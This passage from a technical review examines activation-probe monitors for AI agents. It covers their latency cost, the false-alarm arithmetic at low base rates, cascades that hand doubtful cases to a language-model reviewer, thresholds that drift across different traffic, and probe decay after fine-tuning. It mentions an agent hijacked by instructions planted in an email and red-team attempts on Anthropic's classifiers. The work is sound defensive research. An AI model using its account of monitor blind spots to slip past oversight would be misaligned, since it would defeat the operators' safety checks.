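Alfano and colleagues measured how much the Iris probe slowed a model running on four GPUs with 64 concurrent users. When the probe shared one of those GPUs, the system produced 4.8% fewer tokens per second, and the median time to the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. When the probe had a fifth GPU to itself, throughput fell by only 0.6%. But the operator has to pay for the extra GPU, and output per GPU falls by about 20%.

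The median time for a complete response rose from 3.16 seconds to 3.72 with a shared GPU and 3.50 with a separate one. The probe's arithmetic explains little of this increase, because the probe needs only about 690,000 operations per token, while the model, which uses 23 billion of its parameters for each token, needs about 46 billion. The delay probably comes mostly from moving states, scheduling the probe and holding tokens until their scores arrive. Better serving code may therefore speed up the monitor more than a smaller probe would.

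### Choosing a response

When the score passes the threshold, the software can refuse to run the call, ask the user to confirm it, or send the session to a slower but more accurate check. Refusing is the quickest response but the most disruptive after a false alarm.

Asking the user to confirm an action works only if the user is not the attacker. In the email example, the user never asked the agent to forward the invoices, and would probably refuse if the software showed them the recipient's address. A user who had asked the agent to send a phishing email would approve it. A monitor for harmful requests therefore needs a check that the user does not control.

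### Why most alarms are wrong

Suppose an operator handles a million sessions, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. The monitor catches 94% of the harmful sessions and flags 0.56% of the harmless ones, as the Iris probe did in two separate tests at the same threshold.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions | 94 | 6 | 100 |
| Harmless sessions | 5,599 | 994,301 | 999,900 |

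Only 94 of the 5,693 flags are right, or about 1 in 61. The reason is easier to see in terms of odds:

odds that a flag is right = (harmful sessions / harmless sessions) × (recall / false positive rate)

= (1 / 9,999) × (0.94 / 0.0056) ≈ 1/60

A flag multiplies the odds of harm by 168, but the odds were so low to begin with that harm is still unlikely.

The result depends heavily on the kind of harmless session. The 0.56% was measured on ordinary coding sessions. In the test set that gave the 94% recall, the same threshold flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions, many of which were about cybersecurity. That rate would produce about 54,000 wrong flags, and only 1 flag in 580 would be right.

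A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. At a stricter setting, Alfano and colleagues report a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 0.09% on the coding sessions, which would give 80 correct flags and about 900 wrong ones. But that rate is based on only three false alarms in 3,217 sessions. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.03% to 0.27%, so the number of wrong flags could plausibly be anywhere from 300 to 2,700.

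For half of the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%. An operator would need to test about 30,000 harmless sessions without an alarm to be reasonably confident of a rate that low. Most published tests are much too small for this.

With these numbers, a monitor that blocked every flagged session would interrupt about 60 harmless sessions for each harmful one it stopped. Asking the user for confirmation is easier to tolerate, because at a false alarm rate of 0.56%, someone who used the agent ten times a day would see an unnecessary question about once every 18 days.

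### Sending doubtful cases to a slower check

A second check can remove most of the false alarms without reviewing every session. Suppose a language model reviews the 5,693 flagged sessions, confirms 90% of the harmful ones and clears 98% of the harmless ones. About 85 correct flags and 112 false alarms remain, so 43% of the remaining flags are correct, up from under 2%. Even if each review takes ten seconds, the average delay across all million sessions is less than 0.06 seconds.

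The operator has to measure the second check's error rates on flagged sessions. Harmless sessions that trigger the probe probably resemble attacks more than most do, so a language model that wrongly flags 2% of ordinary sessions could wrongly flag far more of these.

Kramár and colleagues used a more general rule with two thresholds on the probe's score:

| Probe score | Decision |
|---|---|
| At or below the lower threshold | Treat as harmless |
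| Between the thresholds | Ask a language model |
| At or above the upper threshold | Treat as harmful |

A simpler version sends the language model every case whose score is within a fixed distance of a single threshold. Setting the two thresholds separately lets the operator review more cases on one side than on the other.

They tested the rule on their cyberattack prompts, measuring error as a weighted average of false alarms and missed attacks. Their chosen probe had an error of 2.64%, and the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the prompts, had an error of 2.04%. Sending 8% of cases to Flash and leaving the rest to the probe gave a lower error than either alone. They also report outperforming Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. This presumably refers to a different pair of thresholds, because sending 8% of similar prompts to Flash would cost about 8% as much as sending them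 all.

The improvement is uncertain because the error bars overlap for most settings. Sending more prompts to Flash eventually raised the error, apparently because Flash's wrong answers began to replace correct ones from the probe. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger and more expensive model, did worse than Flash as the second check at every cost level.

The upper threshold must be set especially carefully for rare harms, because sessions that score above it are blocked without a second check. If 1 session in 10,000 is harmful, fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmless sessions can score above the threshold, or wrong blocks will outnumber right ones. An operator without enough data to verify that rate could remove the upper threshold and review every alarm. The lower threshold limits how many attacks the system can catch, because sessions below it never reach the language model.

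#### Weighing misses against false alarms

Whether the tenfold weight that Kramár and colleagues gave to false alarms on ordinary prompts is sensible depends on how rare attacks are. If 1 prompt in 10,000 is an attack, the average cost per prompt is roughly

0.0001 × cost of a miss × miss rate + 0.9999 × cost of a false alarm × false alarm rate

The false alarm rate has ten times the weight of the miss rate when a miss is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. An operator who thinks a miss is only 100 times as bad should give the false alarm rate 100 times the weight of the miss rate, which leads to a higher threshold.

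### Separate thresholds for requests and output

Harmless requests and harmless model output have different ranges of scores, so a single threshold can be too strict for one and too lenient for the other. Alfano and colleagues therefore set a threshold for each. They started each threshold at the score that a fixed share of harmless passages of that kind exceeded. They then raised or lowered both by the same amount until the monitor flagged at most 5% of harmless validation sessions.

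The language model Kimi K3 scored the same passages from 0 to 100 by reading the text. Its alarm threshold was 63 for requests and 73 for output, so a score of 70 would raise an alarm for a request but not for output.

With separate thresholds, the Iris probe caught 94.7% of harmful requests and 92.4% of harmful output, with almost equal false alarm rates. At the stricter setting, recall fell to 71.4% for harmful requests and 62.3% for harmful output, widening the gap. A designer who has to avoid false alarms should therefore report recall on the model's own actions separately, because it could be lower than the overall figure.

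The software can also respond differently to the two alarms. An alarm on a request might start a slower check while the model continues, and an alarm on a tool call might hold that call. For the email agent, a third threshold could apply to tool results, where planted instructions arrive.

### One threshold on different traffic

A threshold that meets its target on validation data can miss it badly elsewhere. Alfano and colleagues kept the thresholds with the 5% target fixed for data from several sources:

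| Source of the harmless sessions | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Ordinary coding sessions | 0.56% |
| Automated attack campaign | 2.5% |
| Real use of deployed models | 6.9% |
| Handshake (data supplier) | 9.6% |
| Gray Swan (data supplier) | 19.3% |

The Gray Swan figure is unreliable because, judging by the percentages, it is based on only 57 harmless sessions. The real-use figure does not represent typical traffic, since 45% of the sessions in that group contained harm. But the figures differ enough that an operator cannot assume a false alarm rate from a paper will apply to their own traffic.

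An operator can estimate the false alarm rate without labelling any sessions, because when harm is this rare, the rate is very close to the share of all traffic that the monitor flags. In the example with a million sessions, the two figures are 0.560% and 0.569%. The operator can run the monitor for a few weeks without acting on its alarms, then set the threshold according to how many alarms the second check can handle. Recall is harder to estimate, because a random sample of 10,000 sessions would contain about one harmful case.

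Real traffic is useful for training too. When Alfano and colleagues trained the Iris probe only on data from their automated attack campaign, it had a partial AUROC of 0.698 on sessions from real use and the data suppliers. Replacing part of the training data with sessions from those sources, while keeping the number of labelled passages about the same, raised this to 0.836.

### What deployed monitors read

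Two probes from developers of the largest models read different layers, but both read many tokens. The Gemini probe reads one middle layer at every token of the prompt, and Kramár and colleagues report that their work informed the monitors Google now runs on Gemini. The Anthropic probe described by Cunningham and colleagues reads all layers. According to Alfano and colleagues, it smooths its scores over recent tokens and is trained on one label per turn.

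Anthropic's design grew out of an earlier study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. The study found that linear probes did about as well as a separate text classifier 2% the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra compute, and that they worked well as a first stage. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), a research digest, reports that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have deployed systems in which a probe determines which cases get a more compute-intensive check.

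Attackers have tested Anthropic's newer system more thoroughly than most. In over 1,700 hours of attempts, none found a single method that made it answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model. They were testing the whole system, including the stages after the probe, and were seeking dangerous information in replies rather than harmful tool calls.

OpenAI also puts probes first when monitoring its internal traffic. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0", where "layer" means a stage of review, not a layer of the model. The later stages are a language model that reviews the case, an agent that investigates it, an automated investigation and a human response. Alfano and colleagues describe an activation classifier that OpenAI published in November 2026. The classifier processes each token's state with a small neural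 network, then takes an attention-weighted average in which the weight on older tokens decays. They do not say which of the model's layers it reads.

They also cite cyber monitors that the interpretability company Goodfire built for Kimi K3 in October 2026, as an earlier example of probes running inside serving software. Goodfire did not release that software. None of the published accounts of these systems compares layers for predicting a harmful tool call, so they are of little help in choosing a layer for an agent.

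### When the model changes

Operators often alter a model after training its monitor. They may quantize the model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory, or fine-tune it for a new task. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested whether probes trained on the original model still worked after such changes.

Duan trained linear probes on the last prompt token at six layers of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes had to detect harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, personal information, or unsafe requests among safe ones that looked similar. Duan then applied up to 12 updates to each model and scored the new hidden states with the old probes. With five training samples for each probe, this gave 2,520 comparisons.

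| Update | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (five methods) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 2% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA fine-tuning of a quantized model | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Fine-tuning degraded the probes much more than quantization did, and some probes degraded much more than others. Across all the updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of comparisons for personal information but only 8% for unsafe requests. This difference may be partly due to the choice of updates, since some of the fine-tuning trained the models to remove personal information from text.

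The losses were larger at a strict threshold. For harmful prompts, the median AUROC fell by 0.024, but recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by 10 percentage points.

The information was usually still in the hidden states. In 42 cases, training a new probe on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the loss. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map A from the new states to the old ones, and gives the mapped states to the old probe:

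p = old probe(A·h), where h is a hidden state from the updated model

In a separate test of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and this method repaired them all. The standard was lenient, because a probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. Typical results were much better, with probes for personal information returning to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Mapping the states with mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes worse, so the repair depended on matching each new state to the right old one.

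Duan did not test whether an operator should choose a new layer after an update. Fine-tuning damaged probes at most depths, and the repairs worked without changing layers, so there is no evidence yet that a new layer sweep is necessary. If the operator has to retrain the probe anyway, repeating the sweep takes little extra work and would show whether the old layer is still among the best.

Mapping the states might not be enough for a commitment probe, because commitment labels depend on the model, while Duan's labels all describe the prompt. If fine-tuning changes whether the email agent obeys a planted instruction, even a perfectly repaired probe would predict the old model's behavior. The operator therefore needs new runs from the updated agent to test the probe and reset its threshold.
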